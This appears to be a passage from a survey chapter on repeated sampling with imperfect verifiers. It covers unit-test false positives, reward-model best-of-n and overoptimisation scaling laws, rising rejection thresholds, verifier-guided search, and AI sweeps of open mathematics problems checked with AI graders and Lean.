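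A simple model in the same paper explains why these limits are so low. It divides the HumanEval tasks into easy and hard ones, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama solves the easy tasks, about 58% of the total, 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, 84% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, Llama should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, Llama should stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, the user should not ask Llama at all.

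The best limit on attempts varies by model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, so they could benefit from many more attempts when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference. They studied only tests written by people. Tests that a model writes for itself can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

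### Coverage and unequal difficulty

Mathematics problems usually come without tests, so a system must choose among its answers some other way. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and Iyengar later analysed the same answers. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but majority voting, which submits the most common final answer, was correct for only about 43%.

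Drawing more answers does little for majority voting. It shows more clearly which answer the model gives most often, but if that answer is wrong, the vote stays wrong. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 answers per problem, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried three ways of choosing an answer, two of which used a reward model, and the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

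Coverage would mean little if the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, so Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions with correct final answers to problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of easier school mathematics. The reasoning was sound in 96. For problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 12 solutions, excluding one problem with a wrong answer key. A good enough verifier could probably have picked out many of these solutions, at least on school mathematics.

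The MATH answers also show why an average base rate is misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's success rate per attempt, averaged across the problems, is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, coverage after ten attempts would be 96%. It is actually 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Predicting success across a benchmark therefore requires applying the formula to each problem separately and averaging the results.

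Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Across problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, another small model, have a correlation of 0.80. Dividing the attempts between them added 1.6 percentage points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures were independent.

Iyengar also tested how well the formula predicts success at thousands of attempts from a trial with a few dozen. In a simulation with a fixed false positive rate, its predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average. A power law, which researchers often use for such forecasts, was off by 7.6 points because it kept rising past the ceiling. With the real public tests for CodeContests, the errors were 2.1 points for the formula and 2.8 for the power law. Those tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few, so only some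 problems had a low ceiling.

### Stronger models and the false positive rate

These two papers define the false positive rate differently, so it falls as models get stronger in one and rises in the other. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 − precision), which falls as models improve. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass (f), which rose on HumanEval from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o and followed accuracy almost perfectly across 17 models.

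Both can be true because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and that the tests accept all correct programs. With Iyengar's values for f, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, but only 5% of the strong model's. Yet a wrong program from the strong model is about 20 times as likely to pass as one from the weak model, presumably because its mistakes show up only with unusual inputs. An f measured on a weak model's programs can therefore be far too low for a strong model's.

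For verifiers that give scores, the rise in f may come from where the threshold is set. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers to 500 MATH problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With the same threshold for both, 16 of the 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher overall, whether correct or wrong.

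This comparison covers two related models and one set of problems, so its findings may not hold elsewhere. It also doesn't apply to unit tests, which pass or fail and have no threshold to adjust. Engineers who switch to a new model should measure the verifier's error rates again, whether or not it has a threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Iyengar studied a software agent that wrote patches for real faults and a verifier, a language model that estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of faults when it submitted every patch. Submitting only patches with an estimate of at least 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's method for choosing thresholds set no threshold for one attempt,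 a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, shows what each threshold achieves. It plots t against f for every possible threshold, from the strictest at the lower left, where almost nothing passes, to the most lenient at the upper right, where everything does. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on the base rate p and this curve. As the threshold becomes stricter, the model needs more attempts and accuracy approaches a limit:

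limit = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Here r is the slope of the curve at the lower left, which is the value that t/f approaches at the strictest thresholds. With p = 0.05, a slope of 45 gives a limit of 70% and a slope of 450 gives 96%. If the highest scores go only to correct answers, the limit is 100%. Submitting the highest-scoring of N answers has the same limits as N grows.

With only a few attempts per question, the threshold has to be lenient, so accuracy depends on the upper right of the curve, which puts almost no constraint on the lower left. Dorner and colleagues proved that even a complete record of accuracy up to some number of attempts is compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. If each loosening of the threshold lets in a larger share of wrong answers than the last, as it does for a well-behaved verifier, accuracy cannot fall, but it could still stop improving immediately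 or rise to 100%.

They also found this in experiments. On one school mathematics question, several verifiers performed almost identically when choosing among up to three answers, then diverged as the number grew. On the whole GSM8K benchmark, a small verifier, Qwen3-4B, and a large one, Qwen3-32B, did equally well with few attempts, but the large one did better with more. The benchmark result supports the proofs but doesn't follow from them, because they apply to single questions. To know how a verifier will perform over hundreds of attempts, a developer has to measure it at strict thresholds, which takes many samples because few wrong answers pass.

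### Training on answers that took many attempts

Developers also use resampling to make training data. The model attempts each problem many times, a verifier picks out the answers that pass, and the developers train the model on them. The model can then learn wrong answers or bad reasoning from any false positives. Dorner and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning against a fixed verifier may have the same ceiling as resampling. They prove that if the reward depends only on passing the verifier, the optimal result of training approaches the resampling distribution as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks to zero.

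In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often passing answers are wrong, depending on how many attempts it took to get one. They had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems up to eight times each and accepted any response whose final answer matched the answer key. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 accepted responses from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from. They rejected 28% of responses from problems where one of the first two attempts passed and the other failed, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth.

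With 100 responses per group, chance could explain the difference between 28% and 35% but is unlikely to explain the one between 28% and 49%. The mathematicians also rejected correct final answers that rested on unsound reasoning, so these figures are not comparable with those for programs that fail stricter tests. They are far higher than the roughly 9% of solutions to school problems that Brown and colleagues found unsound. Harder problems and a stricter standard may both contribute to the gap. Two language models that judged larger samples rejected far fewer responses, 24% and 13% in the last group, but their rejection rates rose in the same order across the groups.

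Rao and colleagues also proved that the increase should occur if f is the same on every problem and the verifier accepts every correct answer. When only one of N attempts passes, the model is probably weak on that problem, and a larger N makes the passing answer more likely to be a false positive. Their simplest estimate takes 1/N as the chance that an attempt passes. With an f of 0.02, the chance that the passing answer is a false positive is then 2% for one pass in two attempts, 18% for one in 10 and 49% for one in 25. It reaches 100% for one in 50, because false positives alone would account for a pass rate that low.

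The effect on training is less clear. The tested method trains the model on pairs of answers, one that passed and one that failed. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after four rounds of training, with 2 or 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before training | 2 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
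| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 |

More attempts gave the Llama model about three times as many training pairs but made it slightly worse. They made Qwen3-4B slightly better. When Rao and colleagues trained the Llama model on exactly 5,000 pairs each time, it scored between 21.3 and 21.4 whether it had made 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts. If false positives from extra attempts did serious damage, the score should have fallen as the number of attempts rose.

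Rao and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the correct answers in the answer key with 0. With 16 attempts, the Llama model produced a response matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. Yet after four rounds of training, the model that had made 16 attempts scored 19.1, while the one that had made two scored 12.7. They attribute the low score to a shortage of useful training pairs. More attempts produced many more false positives, but also enough correct answers to make up for them.

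The paper's own method limits attempts without discarding the hard problems. The model makes two attempts, and if both fail, it receives the correct answer and rewrites one of them. The rewritten solution enters the training data only if the model can reach the answer from the reasoning alone. With the damaged answer key, this method matched the false answers in 4.9% of cases and scored 20.4, higher than 2 or 16 attempts. With the correct key, it scored higher than 16 attempts on two of the three models and took about a fifth of the time.

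### When a larger pool improves the verifier

The precision ceiling assumes that t and f stay the same however many answers the model produces. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that this assumption does not always hold. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produce many answers to each question and check them itself. Its performance improved with scale until it beat o1-Preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on popular benchmarks. They attribute part of the gain to "implicit scaling", in which a larger pool of answers makes the checking more accurate.

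Comparing answers is one way to improve verification. If two solutions agree up to the fifth step and then differ, the verifier can check for a mistake at the point where they diverge. Zhao and colleagues also found that answers are harder to check when written in the style in which a model reasons best, so rewriting them first helps. Without these steps, even the leading models of the time were remarkably poor at verification.

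A better verifier raises the ceiling, but the gain depends on the task. If a larger pool doubled t/f from 45 to 90, the ceiling would rise from 70% to 83% on the easier task in the earlier table, but only from 4% to 8% on the harder one. Comparing answers also works poorly when most of them contain the same mistake. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on the 500 MATH problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

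Unit tests do not improve in this way, because each program's result is the same however many others the model has written. A programmer could still use a larger pool by running several passing programs on new inputs. If the task allows only one correct output for each input and the programs' outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, and that input can become a new test.

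## Choosing the answer with the highest reward-model score

Unit tests can't check a poem, a summary or a piece of advice, so developers train a reward model to score such answers as people would judge them. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the system submits the one that scores highest. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, people liked the results significantly better even when n was only 4.

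The highest score among n answers reflects errors in that answer's favor as well as its real quality. How much a larger n helps therefore depends on how large the reward model's errors can get.

### If errors are normally distributed

In the simple model from the first section, quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer's expected quality is half its score:

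expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = score / 2

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, and the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.9. Scores have twice the variance of quality, so the highest-scoring answer's average score is √2 times these values, and its average quality is half its average score.

| Answers drawn (n) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the best answer drawn |
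|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

If errors really behaved like this, cost would be the only reason to stop drawing.

Improving the reward model can raise answer quality more than drawing more answers. If developers halved the standard deviation of its errors, the highest-scoring of 100 answers would have an average quality of 2.24. Reaching that average with the original reward model would take about 800 answers.

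### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. So if the reward model's errors have heavy tails and the quality of answers does not, a very high score mostly indicates a very large error.

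*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about answers that score above a threshold, assuming that errors are independent of quality. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of these answers tends to the average for all answers as the threshold rises, so the benefit of selection disappears. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. Both results carry over to best-of-n, because taking the top scorer is equivalent to picking at random from the answers above a threshold that varies and tends to rise with n.

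Errors with an exactly exponential tail fall between the two results. If quality is standard normal and errors are exponential with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's expected quality levels off at 1.0 and is already very close to that at n = 100. The shape of the errors alone can therefore cause a plateau.

A rare fault in an otherwise reliable reward model can do more damage. Suppose errors are normal as before, but 1 answer in 1,000 also triggers a fault that inflates its score regardless of quality. In the third column of the table, the fault always adds 10 points. In the last column, it adds amounts so large and varied that the answer with the largest fault always scores highest.

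| Answers drawn (n) | Winner's quality, no fault | Fault adds 10 points | Fault adds huge, varied amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 1.77 | 0.00 |

The three cases look almost the same up to 100 answers, so a developer who tested only small values of n would probably miss the fault. At 1,000 answers, the fault has reduced the winner's quality by more than half. If the fault always adds 10 points, quality later recovers, because the system eventually chooses the best of many faulty answers. If the number of points added varies enough, the winner is no better than a random answer, and drawing more answers never helps.

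Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. They also used an optimisation program to search for strings with extreme scores, but the scores it found were only modest. They concluded that the reward models' errors probably have light tails.

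That conclusion is reassuring only for moderate values of n. A fault that affects 1 in 100,000 answers has about an 85% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16,000 texts. Kwa and colleagues' results on thresholds also require errors to be independent of quality, which they acknowledge is probably not true in practice.

### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Researchers had often noticed that too much selection by a reward model makes answers worse, but measuring the effect requires a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) replaced the human judges with a second reward model, a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and 90,000 of these choices served as training data for smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.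 A proxy then picked the answer it scored highest out of n, and the gold model scored that answer.

They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the selected answers differ from the language model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of ordinary answers that score lower. Ordinary answers are equally likely to have any rank, but the rank of the winner has the density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density for winners, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). Since log u averages −1/n for winners, the result is:

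KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n therefore moves away from ordinary answers slowly. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the winner's average gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Both vary smoothly with the size of the proxy. The researchers chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 well.

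The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so the best n depends on the proxy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* summarises the plots as showing that larger proxies peak later and decline more gently. If a proxy's peak comes at n = 100, the formula puts the gold score at 86% of its peak at n = 10, 92% at n = 1,000 and 74% at n = 10,000. The selected answer would be no better than a random one only after about 5 million draws. A developer therefore has a wide margin for error in choosing n, but can't detect the peak from the proxy's own score, which continues to rise after the gold score has peaked.

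Normally distributed, independent errors could not cause this decline, because with such errors quality rises with the score at any n. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may reward length even where it no longer helps. Searching with a larger n turns up more of these unusual answers.

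One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct. The highest-scoring of 100 was a passage about tornadoes, which the gold model scored much lower than the sponge. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model was also wrong on this question, so the measured decline may understate the loss in quality as people would judge it.

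In these experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance; beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one improved the answers, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a better language model does not make it safe to use the same reward model with a larger n.

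### Why accuracy can level off

On mathematics problems, where answers are right or wrong, the accuracy of this kind of selection can level off instead of declining. Brown and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model that ranked highly for judging reasoning, to choose among the answers whose coverage rose above 98%. The accuracy of the chosen answers stopped improving at around 100 answers per problem. On some problems, fewer than 1% of the answers were correct, and the reward model did not reliably rank them at the top.

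Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a formula that covers both outcomes. Divide the reward model's scores into bands. If ties are broken at random, the chance of submitting a correct answer is a sum over the bands:

success = Σ (chance that the winner falls in the band) × (precision in the band)

As N grows, the highest-scoring answer almost always comes from the top score band, so the success rate approaches the precision in that band. With an accept/reject verifier that picks at random among passing answers, the success rate approaches the average precision of those answers, called the precision ceiling. For large N, choosing the highest score does better than this ceiling if precision keeps rising with the score, and worse if mistakes fill the top of the range.

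Suppose 90% of answers score in a low band where 25% are correct, 9.9% score in a middle band where 80% are correct, and 0.1% score in the top band. The table gives the chance of submitting a correct answer for two reward models that differ only in the percentage of top-band answers that are correct.

| Answers drawn (N) | 20% of the top band correct | 95% of the top band correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 61% |
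| 100 | 74% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 95% |

With either reward model, a system that picked at random from the answers in the middle and top bands would approach a success rate of about 80%. Choosing the highest-scoring answer would eventually do much worse than that with one model and much better with the other. At N = 10, the two models differ by only one percentage point.

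Iyengar found both outcomes with the same scoring system, Weaver, which combines several imperfect verifiers. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with 4 to 64 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

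A reward model's accuracy across a whole benchmark can also exaggerate its value for best-of-n. A model that gives high scores to all answers on easy problems and low scores to all answers on hard ones will separate right answers from wrong ones quite well overall. But best-of-n compares answers to the same problem, so this doesn't help it choose between them. Iyengar found that a correct software fix outscored a wrong one 79% of the time across all tasks, but 75% of the time within a task.

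Iyengar's forecasts from small trials were more accurate than a power law's for accept/reject verifiers, but less accurate for top-score selection. For software fixes, the average error was 3.3 percentage points for Iyengar's model and 1.6 for the power law.

### Selecting before the answer is complete

Some systems use a verifier to guide the model as it writes, rather than to score finished answers. The model proposes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores them, and the system continues only from the highest-scoring one. This can save effort on hard problems, but if the verifier wrongly rejects every promising start, the system loses the correct answers that would have followed.

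Yu, Li and Wang compared this method with plain repeated sampling in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), using two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, while a process reward model judges whether the solution's steps are correct. The search proposed eight continuations for every partial solution it kept. The table shows the search's coverage minus that of plain sampling, in percentage points, on the MATH benchmark with DeepSeekMath 7B writing the solutions.

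| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The search was better at every level when it produced one solution but worse at every level when it produced 32. The search had an advantage in this comparison because it proposed eight continuations at each step, and so wrote roughly eight times as much text per finished solution.

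Searches failed mainly because the verifier dropped good partial solutions. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome value model, the language model had produced partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer, but at some step the verifier ranked them all too low to keep. The chance of this happening grows with the number of steps. If each of eight steps had a 5% chance of dropping every good partial solution, the search would fail on about a third of problems before the model wrote a final answer.

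These figures show that if a verifier makes mistakes, using it early can eliminate answers that a better verifier could have chosen later. Because they measure coverage, they don't establish that plain sampling would yield more correct final answers.

Yu and colleagues then made selection partly random, so that a high score made a partial solution more likely to be kept but did not guarantee it. This increased the share of selection steps that kept at least one good partial solution by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On the harder problem sets, settings that gave the verifier less influence generally produced the larger gains. They did not report whether the change restored the coverage of complete searches.

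### How many answers to draw

Since the gold score rises and then falls as n grows, the most direct remedy is to choose an n near the peak. A developer could have people rate the winning answers at several values of n and use the value with the best ratings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the peak depends on M, the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

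In their theoretical model, the data limit the search. A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and only some are relevant to a given prompt. If the quality of each answer is independent of the others, a learner can't infer anything from the comparisons about answers outside the set. Even a perfect learner could then do no better than choose the best relevant answer it had seen. If quality is normally distributed, the quality of that best answer grows only as √(log M).

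Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The gold score at the best n followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A curve in log M fitted that proxy's results almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. In the theoretical model, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

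They recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log M, which means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons could then draw about ten times as many answers, though the theory guarantees a benefit only up to about three times as many. Real reward models also learn patterns that apply to answers outside the data, which the theory excludes, so the rule can't give a specific value for n, only how it should grow.

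A value of n tuned on averages will also be wrong for some prompts. Gao and colleagues note that scores on individual questions do not follow the smooth average curve, as the sponge example shows. A limit on the KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. In the earlier rare-fault example, the KL divergence at n = 1,000 is only 5.9, yet the selected answer has already lost more than half of its quality.

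### Rejecting every answer

Reward models trained on pairs of answers learn which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough. On a hard prompt, best-of-n may therefore submit the least bad of many poor answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, changed the training data by letting the person comparing answers reject them all. They scored this option as zero, so a positive score means a person would probably prefer the answer to no answer.

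A fixed threshold of zero is not enough when n is large, because each additional answer to a hard prompt is another chance for a false positive. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the system accepted 104 bad answers with one answer per prompt and 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the highest-scoring answers improved.

They therefore raised the threshold with n. They collected scores on hard prompts and found F(x), the share of answers that score below x. The threshold τ for n answers is the score at which:

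F(τ)^n = F(0)

The score threshold can be raised with n so that the chance of at least one of n answers passing stays equal to the chance that a single answer scores above zero. If 5% of single answers on hard prompts score above zero, the threshold for 32 answers is the score that only 0.16% of single answers exceed. Operators of face databases make the same kind of adjustment when the gallery grows.

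The system draws answers in small batches and stops when the best answer so far passes the threshold for the number drawn. If none passes, it can decline to answer or refer the question to a person. The table compares two batches of 16 with ordinary best-of-32, which here also accepts a winner only if it scores above zero.

| Method | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Precision | Share of good answers accepted |
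|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 1,539 | 210 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches, threshold fixed at zero | 1,510 | 225 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches, rising threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 94.3% | 65.7% |

Batches with a fixed threshold made the system 22% faster but no more reliable, so the improvement in reliability came from the rising threshold. The rising threshold prevented 147 bad answers but also 486 good ones, or about 3.3 good answers for each bad one. That is worthwhile if a bad answer does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. The rule may suit medical advice but would be a poor choice for drafting film reviews.

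Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They had a model of only 270 million parameters continue reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The logic of the rising threshold does not depend on the task, but the size of the gain probably does. The method also relies on the hard prompts used to set the threshold resembling those that users later send. If new prompts provoke larger errors, more bad answers will pass.

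### Subtracting for uncertainty

Pessimistic selection keeps n large but lowers the scores of answers whose scores are uncertain. Suppose one answer scores 4.0 with a standard error of 1.0, and another scores 3.0 with a standard error of 0.3. Ordinary best-of-n chooses the first. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the scores to 2.0 and 2.4, so pessimistic selection chooses the second. The subtraction matters more as n grows, because more answers reach high scores through large errors.

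Aouad and colleagues cite *Is best-of-n the best of them?* (2025), by Audrey Huang and colleagues, among works showing that pessimism or combining reward models can reduce the damage from excessive selection. They also describe an earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that systems learning from human comparisons can fail when they optimise the most likely reward estimates but succeed when they optimise pessimistic ones, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

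The uncertainty is hard to estimate. Developers can train several reward models and subtract more from an answer's score when the models disagree about it. This works if the models disagree about unusual answers, but, as with averaged judges, it misses errors that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that combining reward models reduces this kind of exploitation but does not eliminate it.

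## AI sweeps of open mathematics problems

An AI model can attempt hundreds of unsolved mathematics problems in a week and produce far more proofs than mathematicians have time to read, so a program is needed to pick out the ones worth reading. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a sweep of 700 problems and used AI to check the proofs. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for a release in October 2026 and checked many of the results with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written as code. DeepMind's AI checker passed many wrong proofs, while Lean passes almost none. But neither shows whether the problem as written is the one mathematicians wanted to solve.

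### From 700 Erdős problems to four new results

Since 2023, Thomas Bloom has run a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia uses Google's Gemini Deep Think model to write, check and revise proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Its verifier marked 212 of the responses as potentially correct.

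Mathematicians then graded these responses. They could not settle 12, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were logically correct. But 50 of those 63 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended and that often made it trivial. Of the remaining 13, 9 were already in the literature and 4 appeared to be new. The table gives precision at each stage by two standards.

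| Stage | Responses left | Share that solve the intended problem | Share that are also new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Passed the AI verifier | 212 | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Graded right or wrong | 200 | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Logically correct | 63 | 21% | 6.3% |
| Solve the intended problem | 13 | 100% | 31% |

The verifier filtered out 488 responses that the mathematicians would otherwise have had to review and roughly tripled precision, but more than nine in ten of the responses it passed were still of no use. Excluding the 12 ambiguous responses, at most 625 problems ended without a correct proof, and the verifier passed a flawed proof for 137 of them, so its false positive rate f was at least 22% per problem. The rate per proof may have been lower, because Aletheia can revise a rejected proof and submit it again. If it submitted five independent drafts per problem,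 an f of about 5% per draft would produce the 22% rate.

The team could not have had specialists read all 212 responses, so mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields first narrowed them to 27. Specialists eventually accepted 13 of those 27, or 48%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the quick first reading may have made the judgements noisier, so it may also have rejected some good solutions.

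Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, the most interesting of the four new results. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because it justified an important step only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, and the paper uses a solution from another run.

A perfect check of the logic would have removed the 137 flawed responses and raised precision from 6.5% to 21%. Correcting the problem statements while keeping the same verifier would have removed the 50 misreadings but raised precision only to 8.7%. Removing both kinds of error requires both measures, and Lean provides only the logic check.

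### How Lean checks a proof

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result that others rely on. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. It reduces the need for researchers to check results personally.

Suppose someone wants to prove that if n is odd, then n × n is odd. They first define n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The proof starts with such a k and must supply a whole number m for which n × n = 2m + 1. Since (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, the number m = 2k² + 2k works. A textbook might present this as obvious, but a Lean proof must give the value of m and justify the algebra.

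Users normally write short commands, called tactics, that generate the detailed steps. A small core program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the check is just as strong if a model found the proof by guessing, copying or accident. The disputed step in problem 1051 would have needed its own proof to pass this check.

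Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add their own assumptions. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that the code contains neither, which a program can do automatically. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, reports that an AI system formalized seven theorems without using "sorry".

Unless Lean's kernel has a bug, it rejects every wrong proof, so the expected number of false positives stays at zero however many proofs the model submits. The precision ceiling for a theorem stated in Lean is therefore 100%. In software security, testing whether an exploit works is a comparable check.

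A bug in the kernel would let no wrong proofs through until a person or model found it, and could let through any number after that, so it would not behave like a small, constant f. A wider search is more likely to find such a bug. Checking proofs with a second kernel written by other people is a strong defence, because a wrong proof would have to exploit a bug in both. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an independent kernel check of this kind for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026.

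Feng and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on Lean. The first was that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a model restricted to Lean cannot use most known theorems. That obstacle has shrunk quickly. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a statement from OpenAI that, for the August results, the model first found each argument and only later translated it into Lean. The second reason was that an expert must still judge whether the formal theorem captures the intended problem, and this remains true.

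### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it reported results on about 9% of them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from one agent and one prompt. On average, a result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

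Going by OpenAI's account, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases in *On mass-produced math*. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems tried.

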